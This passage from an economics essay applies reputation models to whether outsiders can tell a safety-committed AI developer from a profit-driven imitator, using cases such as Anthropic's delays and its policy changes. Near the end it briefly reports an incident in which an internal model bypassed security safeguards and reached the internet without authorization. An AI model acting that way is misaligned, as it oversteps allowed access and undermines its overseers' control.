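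Every group raced for the same prize, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour the prize caused. The players were also anonymous and had no customers, and nobody outside the race could get hurt. The experiment does show that many people will accept a large risk of losing everything when a small lead decides a contest, even though both players together would do much better by agreeing to be safe. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the game with advanced language models, which followed more extreme strategies than people did.

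### What do developers think they are racing for?

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it will lose to rivals without AI that builds its own successors, a passage Mowshowitz highlights. This suggests that the company expects that being late to develop such AI would hurt it badly, but not necessarily that it expects only one winner. If several developers automated their research, each might need to do so just to keep its customers.

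A developer can warn publicly about AI risk and still strongly want to win the race. Amodei's call to slow down could mean that he thinks the prize is smaller than the danger, but a developer that believed in an enormous prize might make the same call. In the UChicago Harris article, Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may want industry-wide rules because common limits let each of them be careful without losing ground.

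OpenAI's goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028 sets a date for an important stage, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI thinks being first would be worth. Neither company has published an estimate of W or Δπ. Outsiders have to infer them from the companies' spending and pace of model releases, but a company would also spend heavily and move fast in an ordinary competitive market that was growing quickly.

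### Is anyone winning?

Choi and colleagues list several good reasons to expect some advantage from being first. A developer with more users collects more data to improve its models, and customers who have built a model into their work find it hard to switch. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown about tenfold a year, so a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. Most important for a winner-take-all race, a developer with better AI can use it to build the next model faster.

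The race had not produced a single winner by late 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI were both still growing fast and competing on price. According to Ramp, customers can move billions of dollars of spending to a new model within a month, so they are not yet locked in.

Other developers also catch up quickly. OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, and let anyone download and run it. Such open-weight models limit what a leader can charge for anything they do equally well. They also make second place less valuable, because every other developer has to compete with them too. A company's incentives depend on how much more the leader earns than the runner-up, and that gap could stay large for a few months after each release even if it never became permanent.

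Close competition today is only weak evidence that competition will stay close once AI does most of the research. Suppose two developers improve at the same rate, three months apart. If AI abilities double every year, the leader's models are about 19% better than its rival's. If progress speeds up until abilities grow tenfold every three months, the same three-month lead makes them ten times better. A lead that hardly matters now could therefore become decisive without getting any longer.

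The same closeness could make a real race more dangerous. If no developer can ever pull away, W is small and reputation has little to outweigh. But if one eventually can, today's rivals are in the position Armstrong and colleagues found riskiest, in which the leader knows others are just behind and a small cut in safety might decide who wins.

### When belief is enough

A developer acts on its beliefs about the prize, even if they are uncertain or wrong. In the earlier example, with a prize of ten times V, a five-point gain from carelessness, a 30% hazard and a one-in-five chance of discovery, a developer will skip safety work if it thinks there is more than about a one-in-four chance that such a prize exists. If there is no prize, the developer will still have skipped the work, and will have risked its reputation for nothing.

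Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a race that began with such a mistake. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own long-range missiles. In 1961, when it had 40 of them, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

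## How can a self-interested firm gain by imitating a committed one?

The trust games so far have assumed that everyone knows the developer cares only about profit. Under that assumption, if everyone also knows which round is the last, no one trusts the developer even in the first. In 1982 two pairs of economists showed that this result changes if outsiders see even a small chance that a firm will behave in a certain way regardless of profit. They were studying monopolists with a reputation for fighting off rivals, but the argument also applies to a seller with a reputation for careful work.

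### The chain-store game

*The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978) describes a monopolist with shops in several towns, say 20. Each town has one local business that could open a rival shop. These potential entrants decide one after another, and each knows what happened in the earlier towns. When a rival enters, the monopolist can share the market or fight, for example by cutting prices until both lose money. The payoffs below are from *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982).

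| | Monopolist | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | a | 0 |
| Entrant enters, monopolist shares | 0 | b |
| Entrant enters, monopolist fights | −1 | b − 1 |

Here a is more than 1 and b is between 0 and 1. An entrant's expected payoff from entering is b minus the probability of a fight, so it enters if that probability is below b. If b is 0.5, it enters when a fight is less likely than not.

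In the last town, the monopolist has no later rivals to frighten, so it would share the market with an entrant, and the rival therefore enters. By backward induction, the same happens in every town. If a is 2, the monopolist earns nothing, but it would have earned 40 if all 20 rivals had stayed out.

The theory's prediction is hard to believe. In *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, Wolitzky (2024) considers a monopolist that has fought the first 100 of 1,000 entrants. According to the theory, the 101st should still enter, confident that the monopolist will share. Selten himself expected well-informed people not to follow the theory, and explained this by the limits of human reasoning.

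### A one per cent doubt

Kreps and Wilson kept the players fully rational and changed what they know. In their version, the monopolist may be "tough", meaning it prefers fighting to sharing and always fights. An ordinary monopolist has the payoffs in the table. Only the monopolist knows which type it is, and the entrants begin by believing there is a small probability p that it is tough.

If the monopolist ever shares a market, everyone learns that it is ordinary. Selten's argument applies from then on, so all later rivals enter and the monopolist earns nothing more. Sharing with an early entrant saves the cost of one fight but loses the profit from every later town where the rival would have stayed out. An ordinary monopolist would rather fight, and early entrants foresee this and stay out.

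An entrant stays out if p, the probability it assigns to the monopolist being tough, is above bⁿ and enters if p is below it, where n is the number of entrants left, including itself. With b at 0.5 and p at 1%, the threshold is 0.8% when seven entrants are left and 1.6% when six are left, so entrants stay out until only six remain. In the 20-town game, an ordinary monopolist therefore earns 28 from the first 14 towns and, on average, nothing from the last six.

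Even a tiny doubt has this effect. If the entrants think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the monopolist is tough, they are deterred until only nine of them are left. At one in a million, they are deterred until 19 are left. These numbers do not depend on the initial number of towns, so deterrence lasts for almost all of a very long game. The entrants' payoffs matter more. If b is 0.9, they risk little by entering, and a 1% belief that the monopolist is tough deters them only while at least 44 are left.

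### How the bluff ends

Bayes' rule gives the change in a belief when new evidence arrives. A tough monopolist always fights, so in this game the rule is simple:

belief after a fight = belief before ÷ overall chance of a fight.

When six entrants are left and one enters, an ordinary monopolist in this equilibrium fights about 31% of the time. Suppose there are 10,000 monopolists, of which 100 are tough and 9,900 ordinary. All 100 tough ones fight, and so do 3,100 of the ordinary ones. Tough monopolists make up 100 of the 3,200 that fight, so a fight raises the entrants' belief that the monopolist is tough from 1% to 3.1%. If every ordinary monopolist fought, the belief would stay at 1%, because a fight would be no evidence of toughness.

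In equilibrium at this stage, an ordinary monopolist can neither always fight nor always give in. If ordinary monopolists never fought, a single fight would prove that a monopolist was tough and scare off all the remaining entrants, so an ordinary one would want to fight. If they always fought, entrants would learn nothing from a fight and the next one would enter anyway, so an ordinary monopolist would have no reason to fight. The monopolist therefore randomizes, fighting with a probability that leaves the next entrant indifferent between entering and staying out. That entrant stays out with probability 1/a. Fighting lowers the monopolist's payoff by 1 and brings an expected gain of a × 1/a, which is also 1, so the monopolist is willing to randomize.

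The thresholds follow from Bayes' rule. The last entrant stays out only if it believes the monopolist is tough with probability at least b. The second-to-last entrant stays out if the overall chance of a fight is at least b. The monopolist fights just often enough that seeing a fight raises the belief that it is tough from p to b. The chance of a fight is therefore p/b, so p must be at least b². Each extra entrant multiplies the threshold by b.

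The table follows a monopolist that faces entry in each of the last six towns and fights as long as its strategy allows.

| Entrants left | Belief that it is tough | Chance that an ordinary monopolist fights | Belief after a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1% | 31% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 48% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 47% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 43% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 100% |

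An ordinary monopolist has about a 1% chance of fighting five times in a row. Since about 1% of monopolists are tough, one that has fought five times in a row is about equally likely to be tough or ordinary.

Discounting makes little difference to this result. An ordinary monopolist gives up at the first challenge only if its discount factor is below 1/(a + 1), or one third when a is 2. Kreps and Wilson also point out that if every entrant knows the monopolist is ordinary but isn't sure that the others know, the monopolist may still fight to maintain that uncertainty.

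Their equilibrium assumes that a fight never makes entrants think the monopolist is less likely to be tough. Without that assumption, stranger equilibria are possible, including one in which even a tough monopolist shares the market because entrants would take a fight as a sign of weakness.

### Fights that actually happen

In Kreps and Wilson's game, the monopolist never has to fight early on because nobody enters. In Milgrom and Roberts's *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982), it does, because some entrants have such poor alternatives that they enter even when they are sure the monopolist will fight.

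In this model, the monopolist always loses money by fighting, but only it knows how much. Entrants also allow for small chances that it follows a fixed rule of always fighting or one of always sharing. A monopolist without a fixed rule fights if its cost is below a cutoff, so it never has to choose at random. Each fight shows entrants that the cost is below that cutoff. As the end approaches, the cutoff falls, and monopolists that would have fought earlier begin to share.

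Milgrom and Roberts also calculate how much a monopolist will spend on fights to protect its reputation. Suppose that one rival in five enters even when it is sure to be fought, and that the monopolist's discount factor is 0.8. With a long future ahead, the monopolist will fight if each fight costs no more than 1.8 times what it gains when a rival stays out. It will accept more expensive fights if its future is longer or its discount factor is higher. Fighting can still deter rivals when the chance that the monopolist follows a fixed rule is extremely small, as long as that chance isn't zero.

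### A developer that might be committed

We can apply this to AI using the earlier trust game, in which a developer earns 2 from careful work and 3 from careless work if buyers trust it. Buyers trust the developer only if they think it is more likely than not to be careful, which corresponds to b = 0.5. They believe there is a 1% chance that the developer is a commitment type, which is careful whatever the payoff. Otherwise it is a strategic type, which is careful only as long as care is more profitable. Everyone knows that the game lasts ten years.

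If buyers were certain the developer was strategic, they would never trust it, and it would earn 1 a year, or 10 in all. With the 1% doubt, a strategic developer is careful for the first three years and buyers trust it. In the fourth year it is careful with probability 64%, which is still enough for buyers to trust it. From the fifth year on, as long as the record is clean, the chance of careful work is exactly one half and buyers trust the developer only some of the time. Without discounting, a strategic developer expects to earn 15. In a 100-year game it would be careful for the first 93 years and earn 195, close to the 200 it would get if it could commit to being careful every year.

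The developer's imitation benefits its customers while it lasts, unlike the monopolist's bluff, which harmed its rivals. In the first three years, customers get the same careful work from a strategic developer as from a committed one, so they don't need to tell the two apart.

A seller that customers don't trust may get no customers, and so no chance to show that it is careful. This makes building a reputation harder for a seller than for a monopolist, which gets plenty of chances to fight rivals that don't fear it and prove them wrong. The developer in the trust game avoids this problem because distrustful buyers still use its model for minor tasks and see how it works.

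### A limited number of surprises

The result so far depends on assuming the right kind of unusual player. A 1% chance that a monopolist always shares the market would not deter entry. Wolitzky describes a 1986 theorem by Fudenberg and Maskin, which shows that a small chance of a suitably designed type can support almost any outcome that is better for every player than the one-round equilibrium. Kreps and Wilson suspected this, and admitted that game theory provides no way to choose which small doubt to assume.

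In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Fudenberg and Levine (1989) call the action that the long-lived player would most like to commit to publicly the Stackelberg strategy. They show that if buyers give any positive probability to a type that always takes this action, a sufficiently patient player earns nearly as much in every Nash equilibrium as it would from the public commitment. This holds whatever other types buyers consider possible. The folk theorem, by contrast, allows a patient developer in the trust game to earn anything from 1 to 2.

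The proof works by counting how often careful work can surprise buyers. Suppose a developer is careful every time, and buyers start with a 1% belief that it is committed. Whenever buyers refuse to trust it, they must think that care is at most 50% likely. When they then see careful work, Bayes' rule at least doubles their belief that it is committed. That belief can double six times, from 1% to 64%, but not a seventh, because no probability exceeds 100%. Buyers can therefore withhold trust at most six times, however long the game lasts and whatever else they suspect.

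At worst, all six refusals come at the beginning. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, gives the resulting minimum for the developer's average payoff per round, which in this game is

2 × δ⁶ + 0 × (1 − δ⁶).

The 2 is what the developer earns from careful work that buyers trust, and the 0 is what it earns from careful work that they don't. With a discount factor δ of 0.99, it earns at least 1.88 a round, and with 0.95, at least 1.47. With 0.8, the minimum is 0.52, which is no help, since the developer could get 1 by always being careless.

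The minimum depends on how often buyers see the developer's conduct. With a 10% discount rate and a 30% yearly chance that the game ends, δ is about 0.64 for yearly rounds and the minimum is 0.13. If buyers observe a full round every month, δ is 0.96 and the minimum rises to 1.60. A developer that expects the game to end soon can still gain from building a reputation for qualities customers notice quickly, such as reliability.

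The theorem guarantees only that a strategic developer could earn this much by always being careful. Its equilibrium strategy must therefore earn at least as much, but the developer doesn't have to be careful every time. It might earn more by being careful most of the time.

Wolitzky adds that steady care convinces buyers that the developer will keep being careful, but not that it is the committed type. That is enough for a buyer who wants good work this year, but some buyers also want to know something that conduct alone can't reveal. In an example Wolitzky takes from work by Pei, diners want a cook who is both talented and hard-working, and years of hard work do not prove talent. Similarly, years of care would not prove that a developer is able to make a powerful model safe.

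The theorem also assumes that each buyer thinks only about the current round. A customer planning to rely on one developer for years might suspect that the developer will be careful only until the customer depends on it. Careful behavior before that point cannot disprove the suspicion, so the guarantee can fail for customers who look far ahead.

### When buyers see only traces

Buyers seldom observe carelessness directly. They see its results, and careful developers have accidents too. In 1992 Fudenberg and Levine extended the theorem to such cases. If a patient firm behaves consistently, the evidence buyers see will, with high probability, surprise them only a limited number of times, so they eventually predict it well. But if careful and careless work produce almost the same evidence, buyers can go on believing that a careful firm is careless because nothing they see contradicts that belief.

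In the earlier example, a careful developer causes a disaster once in 500 years and a careless one once in 50, so a year without a disaster is only 1.02 times as likely under the careful developer. A buyer who starts out 1% confident that a developer is careful would need to see about 250 such years to become 50% confident. A single disaster is ten times as likely under the careless developer, so it would cancel the evidence from about 126 disaster-free years.

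Outside tests could build a reputation for care far more quickly. If a test exposes careless work half the time and never flags a careful developer, each pass doubles the odds that the developer is careful, and seven passes raise observers' belief that it is careful from 1% to above 50%.

Noise also allows a strategic firm to cheat occasionally without giving itself away, and over a long enough time its reputation wears out.

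### Reputation in the laboratory

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, had people play an eight-round lending game. In each round a lender decided whether to make a loan, and a borrower who received one decided whether to repay it. Most borrowers earned more by defaulting, but the experimenters set the payoffs so that some earned more by repaying. Lenders knew how common these "honest" borrowers were, but not which kind they were facing.

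Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, gives the payoffs for the version in which 33% of borrowers were honest. A lender earned 40 from a repaid loan, lost 100 on a default and got 10 for not lending. An ordinary borrower earned 60 by repaying, 150 by defaulting and 10 without a loan. Lending was therefore worthwhile only if the chance of repayment was at least 79%. By Kreps and Wilson's reasoning, ordinary borrowers should always repay in the first three rounds and begin to default in the fourth.

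After many repetitions of the game, people behaved roughly as predicted. Defaults became more common towards the end, although ordinary borrowers repaid more often, and for longer, than the theory predicted. Camerer and Weigelt explained this by supposing that lenders expected some ordinary borrowers to act honestly anyway. If lenders put that share at 17%, they would initially believe that a borrower had a 44% chance of being honest, instead of 33%, and defaults should begin one round later. A figure of about 17% also fitted sessions in which 10% of borrowers were honest, and even sessions in which none were.

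The agreement is less impressive than it looks. Schmidt points out that each estimate came from the single round in which substantial defaulting began. When Schmidt fitted several models to the data from all the rounds and from a later experiment, the size of every adjustment to the theory varied across versions of the game.

That later experiment, by Neral and Ochs, contradicted the theory more directly. It reduced what ordinary borrowers earned by defaulting. In the mixed part of the equilibrium, lenders lend just often enough to keep such a borrower indifferent between repaying and defaulting. A borrower with less to gain from default needs less encouragement to repay, so the theory predicts that lenders will lend less often and that borrowers will behave as before. Schmidt reports that the data contradicted both predictions, and that no homemade belief of the kind Camerer and Weigelt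 proposed could explain the difference.

Jung, Kagel and Levin tested the chain-store game itself. Even without any tough monopolists, they found no sign of the complete collapse that Selten's argument predicts. Monopolists built reputations, but again not quite in the way the theory describes.

The experiments therefore support the general idea that self-interested people imitate honest ones, and do so less as the end of the game approaches. They give much less support to the exact probabilities the equilibrium predicts. In the experiments, a default was also obvious as soon as it happened.

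### What a clean record leaves open

In the 100-year trust game, buyers who have seen 93 years of perfect work still put only a 1% probability on the developer being committed. Both types were certain to be careful in all of those years, so the record does not help buyers tell them apart. Buyers were right to trust the developer in those years, but the record gives them no reason to expect care in the game's final year.

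Outsiders learn about a developer's type only when a strategic developer might have behaved differently. Suppose care is so expensive one year that only one in five strategic developers would still choose it. A developer that is careful that year raises outsiders' belief that it is committed from 1% to 4.8%. Being careful in three such years would raise it to 56%.

A strategic developer could stop taking care if the prize for winning an AI race were large enough, just as it would in the last round of a repeated game. If outsiders could not predict when this would happen, they would keep trusting the developer because of its record from years when care was profitable.

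## Can outsiders tell a safety-committed developer from an imitator?

Customers, employees and governments want to know whether an AI developer will still be careful when care is no longer profitable. They cannot learn this from years of careful and profitable work, because a strategic developer would have done the same. They have to look for actions that a strategic developer would not have taken.

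Suppose an act costs a developer c and earns it B in extra trust from customers, staff, investors and regulators. A strategic developer does it if B is greater than c. A committed developer also values the safety itself, by an amount k, so it acts if B + k is greater than c. The act separates the two only if

B < c < B + k.

Delaying a model by six weeks would cost Anthropic about $2.5 billion in profit, by the earlier estimate of $1.7 billion a month. If the delay earned it trust worth $1 billion, only a developer that cared about safety for its own sake would accept the loss. If the trust were worth $5 billion, any developer would delay, so outsiders couldn't tell from the delay whether a developer cared about safety for its own sake.

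Outsiders rarely know c or B, so they have to judge how likely a strategic developer was to do what they observed. A broken promise is evidence against commitment, but a committed developer may sometimes break one. Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance a developer is committed. If 40% of committed developers and 80% of strategic ones would drop a certain promise, seeing the developer drop it lowers that chance to 11%.

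### Four months without a general release

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at finding security flaws in software, in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's explanation that the company was waiting for stronger safeguards against cyberattacks and meanwhile let only a small group of cyber-defence partners use the models. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

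Outsiders cannot easily check how much revenue a developer loses by holding back a model. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, although most customers had no access to the new models until June, and nobody knows how much faster it would have grown with earlier access. A developer that is short of chips also gives up less by holding back a model that it could not have served to everyone. Outsiders could see the restriction from April, when Anthropic announced it, but they have only the company's word that the models existed in February.

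A strategic developer might well have waited too. If a customer had used the model for a major attack, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and new regulation a few months before its stock market listing. The warning also advertised how powerful the model was. The techtrenches.dev post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* mentions, without endorsing, a theory that the company meant to raise its valuation. The same post reports that about forty companies had access and that an unauthorized group got in on the first day through a contractor at an outside vendor. The break-in shows that a developer can publicly restrict a model and still guard it poorly, though it doesn't show that Anthropic was insincere.

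The delay was one of nine decisions that Amodei listed in October as costly to Anthropic and good for safety. Another was to turn away companies under Chinese control, which a developer seeking favour in Washington might also do. A third was to make the safeguards against biological weapons so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals use them as a selling point against Anthropic. These safeguards are better evidence of a commitment to safety, since they annoy paying customers every day and mostly protect people who are not customers. But a strategic developer would also have some reason to adopt them, because it could be sued after an attack.

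### One promise kept and another dropped

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 and the government punished it, both in public view. The company went to court to challenge its designation as a security risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

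A strategic developer might have refused at first, to please its staff and foreign customers, without expecting the government to respond so harshly. Once the government did, such a developer would have had a strong reason to settle, but Anthropic was still fighting eight months later. This is the best evidence of commitment in the company's record. It isn't conclusive, because giving in might have driven away researchers, and Anthropic's revenue grew very fast throughout the dispute. Google, by contrast, chose in February 2025 to remove from its AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms.

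In the same month as the refusal, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. The first version, from September 2023, committed it to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep them safe. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with published safety goals, and the company grades its own progress towards them. According to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained the change to *Time* by saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

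Anthropic kept its promise to pause while its valuation rose from about $4 billion to $183 billion, then dropped it in the month it raised money at $380 billion. Such a promise doesn't constrain a developer until a model is dangerous enough to trigger it, so keeping it for the first two years was little evidence of commitment. The promise was also weaker than it looked, because since October 2024 the policy had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection.

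Would a committed developer have kept it? Kaplan argued that one company pausing while others sprint does not make the world safer. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the user RogerDearnaley supposes that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then make everyone less safe.

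The commitment types in the earlier models follow a fixed rule. A developer committed to a good outcome instead adjusts to its rivals, as does a developer interested only in profit, so the two may behave identically for years. Their behavior would differ if their rivals offered to stop. In Anthropic's June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, the company offered to pause if its competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same. According to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic will never have to keep this pledge because at least one competitor will always refuse. For now the pledge doesn't require Anthropic to give anything up, so it is poor evidence of a commitment to safety. If an agreement came close, a developer interested only in profit would start to find fault with the verification.

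A single belief about whether Anthropic is "committed" is also too crude to describe what it did that month. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models in certain ways, and it gave up a limit on its own pace. A company can be firm about how customers use its models but flexible about its own pace, so Anthropic's conduct towards the Pentagon is little help in predicting whether it would stop training a dangerous model.

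### A delay that investors liked

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had taken several voluntary steps to slow down. The main one was to delay pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

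Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. By the close they were up 15.9%, according to AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026). 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, puts the gain in the company's value at $190 billion. Many other factors could have moved the price, so the rise doesn't establish that investors reward caution.

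The shares had traded for only six days before the announcement, and their price was volatile. On the second day they lost most of their first-day gain (Nolan, *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading*, 2026). The following week they fell below their $83 IPO price (Reuters, *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound*, 2026). They then rose 10.98% on the Friday before the announcement, while the Nasdaq gained 2.31% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026). If they had responded to the market as strongly on Monday, when the Nasdaq gained 1.45%, they would have risen about 7% without any news. This estimate is weak because it relies on the ratio from one Friday, but little other data is available.

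정 also mentions bargain hunting and a report, published the same day, that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Some investors may have been responding to the company's evident ability rather than its caution. The delay itself could have suggested strength, since a developer that is comfortably ahead loses the least by waiting.

If the announcement caused even one fiftieth of the rise, it was worth $3.8 billion to shareholders, more than the estimated $2.5 billion cost of the delay. In that case, a developer interested only in its share price would have made the same announcement. A delay is therefore weaker evidence of a developer's motives when investors welcome it more.

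This test depends on how Amodei expected the market to react, rather than on how it did. If Amodei expected the shares to fall, the decision is better evidence of commitment than it appears from the share price. But Anthropic made the announcement eleven days after its listing, so a fall would not have reduced the money it had just raised.

The delay may also have been a smaller sacrifice than it seems. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Both could be right, since six weeks is how much ground Anthropic might lose to rivals, while the two or three days measure how much safer the delay makes everyone else. A commenter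 on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished training other models and would have had a gap anyway. Another replies that if the pause were a cover for such a gap, an employee would probably reveal it.

The other steps may be harder to copy. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. It will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve the next, though outsiders cannot check that it does. Lifland estimates that if the company keeps this up, the wait will delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

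Anthropic has also given independent evaluators almost the same access as employees. A careful developer gives up a little time and some confidentiality by doing this, but it could ruin one that was hiding something. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, an act reveals a hidden quality if those who have the quality lose less by doing it, and admitting inspectors fits this better than a delay does. Admitting them is convincing only if they can publish bad news and the developer cannot easily replace them.

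### What other developers promised

Like Anthropic, other developers have made safety promises that depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI revised its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, in April 2025 and reserved the right to loosen its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google described the safeguards in its February 2025 framework as recommendations for the whole industry that would protect society only if other developers adopted them too. Meta's framework of the same month covers models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so its promises may no longer apply once another company's model offers the same help.

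If every developer has such a clause, a reckless release by one would allow all the others to relax their safeguards, so those safeguards depend on the least careful developer holding back.

The table applies the test to these developers.

| Act | Cost to the developer | Who could see it | What a strategic firm would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adds its rival clause, April 2025 | None, and it may save money later | Anyone who read the policy | The same |
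| OpenAI delays training its most powerful models, September 2026 | Time lost to rivals | Only insiders, until OpenAI disclosed it | Probably the same, to avoid a worse incident |
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before any safety report, spring 2025 | Criticism from researchers and politicians | Anyone who looked for the report | The same, if few customers cared |
| Meta promises to stop developing a model that poses a critical risk it cannot reduce, February 2025 | None until a model reaches that point | Outsiders see the promise but not Meta's assessment | The same |
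| xAI misses its own May 2025 deadline for a final safety framework and publishes one in August | Some criticism | Anyone who remembered the deadline | The same, if few customers cared |

OpenAI's delay is the only one of these acts that obviously required a large sacrifice. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the delay followed an incident in which an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. A strategic developer would also want to fix such a fault before training a more powerful model. The other acts would do little to change a careful observer's mind, although a developer that misses its own deadlines for publishing safety documents may lack competence or interest.

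### Does imitation raise standards?

Amodei's "Race to the Top" strategy is meant to get other developers to copy responsible practices. A leading developer shows that a practice is possible, and competition for staff and customers pushes the others to adopt it. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it.

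Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google did so in May 2024. More recently, the White House persuaded developers to endorse outside evaluation a few weeks after Anthropic committed to it. This sequence fits Amodei's theory that one developer's example pushes others to adopt safety measures, although public pressure on the whole industry could also have produced it. Copying can also lower standards. Six months after Anthropic adopted a clause allowing it to loosen its safeguards if a rival lacked comparable ones, OpenAI added a similar clause.

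If the strategy works and every developer admits evaluators, doing so no longer distinguishes anyone, and a developer that wants to look safer than the rest has to do something more expensive. Standards could keep rising for as long as being seen as the safest is worth the extra cost.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build AI that improves itself. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, count more than 1,000 signatories, including Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize for his work on contract theory. The signatories and Amodei agree that a reputation for safety attracts money and talent. Amodei thinks this pushes rivals to improve, while the signatories consider it a reason to distrust the company that benefits.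 In terms of the test, a large B encourages good conduct but also makes that conduct weaker evidence of commitment.

Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the organizers' charges that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as an advantage, that it dropped its commitment to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. The first two charges are matters of record. However, the signatories' motives vary. Some want AI development to stop, others want it to go as fast as possible, and a few run or founded rival companies.

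In October, after Anthropic's draft of a federal AI safety bill leaked, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI criticized the company's lobbying. Anthropic replied that the draft did not include everything it wanted, which Calvin said avoided the main issue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that a company's opening draft shows what it would be content with, and finds the terms poor. In November, Amodei asked for stronger rules, including government power to block dangerous training runs. Asking for regulation is ambiguous evidence of a commitment to safety, since a developer that already meets a standard gains when others must meet it too.

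Two early investors came away from talks with Anthropic's leaders with the impression that the company had committed not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said did advance the frontier. Some people who received this assurance now think Amodei went back on it. Some employees have said that holding back was a strategy at the time and never a firm policy. An informal assurance like this is a poor test of whether a developer is committed to safety, because outsiders cannot establish what the developer promised.

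The strongest criticism applies even if Anthropic is sincere. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Jacob Coxon called the safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic inadequate, but not fake, given the competitive pressure on both companies, whose researchers see the dangers but carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger and said that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. If Hubinger is right, outsiders who knew that a developer was committed to safety still would not know whether it was safe.

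Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a developer that races to lead by example also makes its rivals race. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but says leading by example works less well from behind. Whether the strategy does more good than harm therefore depends on how much safety the copied practices add and how much time the extra speed takes away, and nobody has measured either.

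### Is imitation good enough while it lasts?

An optimist can reply that motives don't matter as long as the conduct is good. In the trust game, customers got the same careful work from an imitator as from a committed developer. Even after an imitator stops behaving well, the safety methods it published stay available to everyone, and a law it supported to improve its image still binds it.

The reply works only for conduct that outsiders can observe. An imitator has no reason to be careful where outsiders can't see, so it may publish an excellent safety report and neglect precautions in the internal use of its models. The trust game had only one kind of care, which buyers saw every year, but a frontier developer chooses among hundreds of precautions, and an imitator has an incentive to spend on the visible ones. On the first day that forty companies had access to Mythos, an unauthorized group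 gained access too. This may be an example of neglecting a less visible precaution, although a committed developer can also make mistakes.

An imitator's good behavior is also a poor guide to the most important decision, which is how much power to give a developer. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post does not expect Amodei to fake a pause unless superintelligence is only months away, because faking one now would sacrifice trust for very little gain. The commenter means this as reassurance, but a strategic developer would reason the same way. Such a developer could imitate a safety-committed one perfectly until it had power, so its earlier behavior would not help people predict how it would use that power.

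Outsiders can avoid having to guess a developer's motives by asking for arrangements that work whether it is committed to safety or only imitating that commitment. A customer who can cancel, an evaluator who can publish and a regulator who can stop a training run all limit the harm an imitator can do.

### When the effort to look good makes conduct worse

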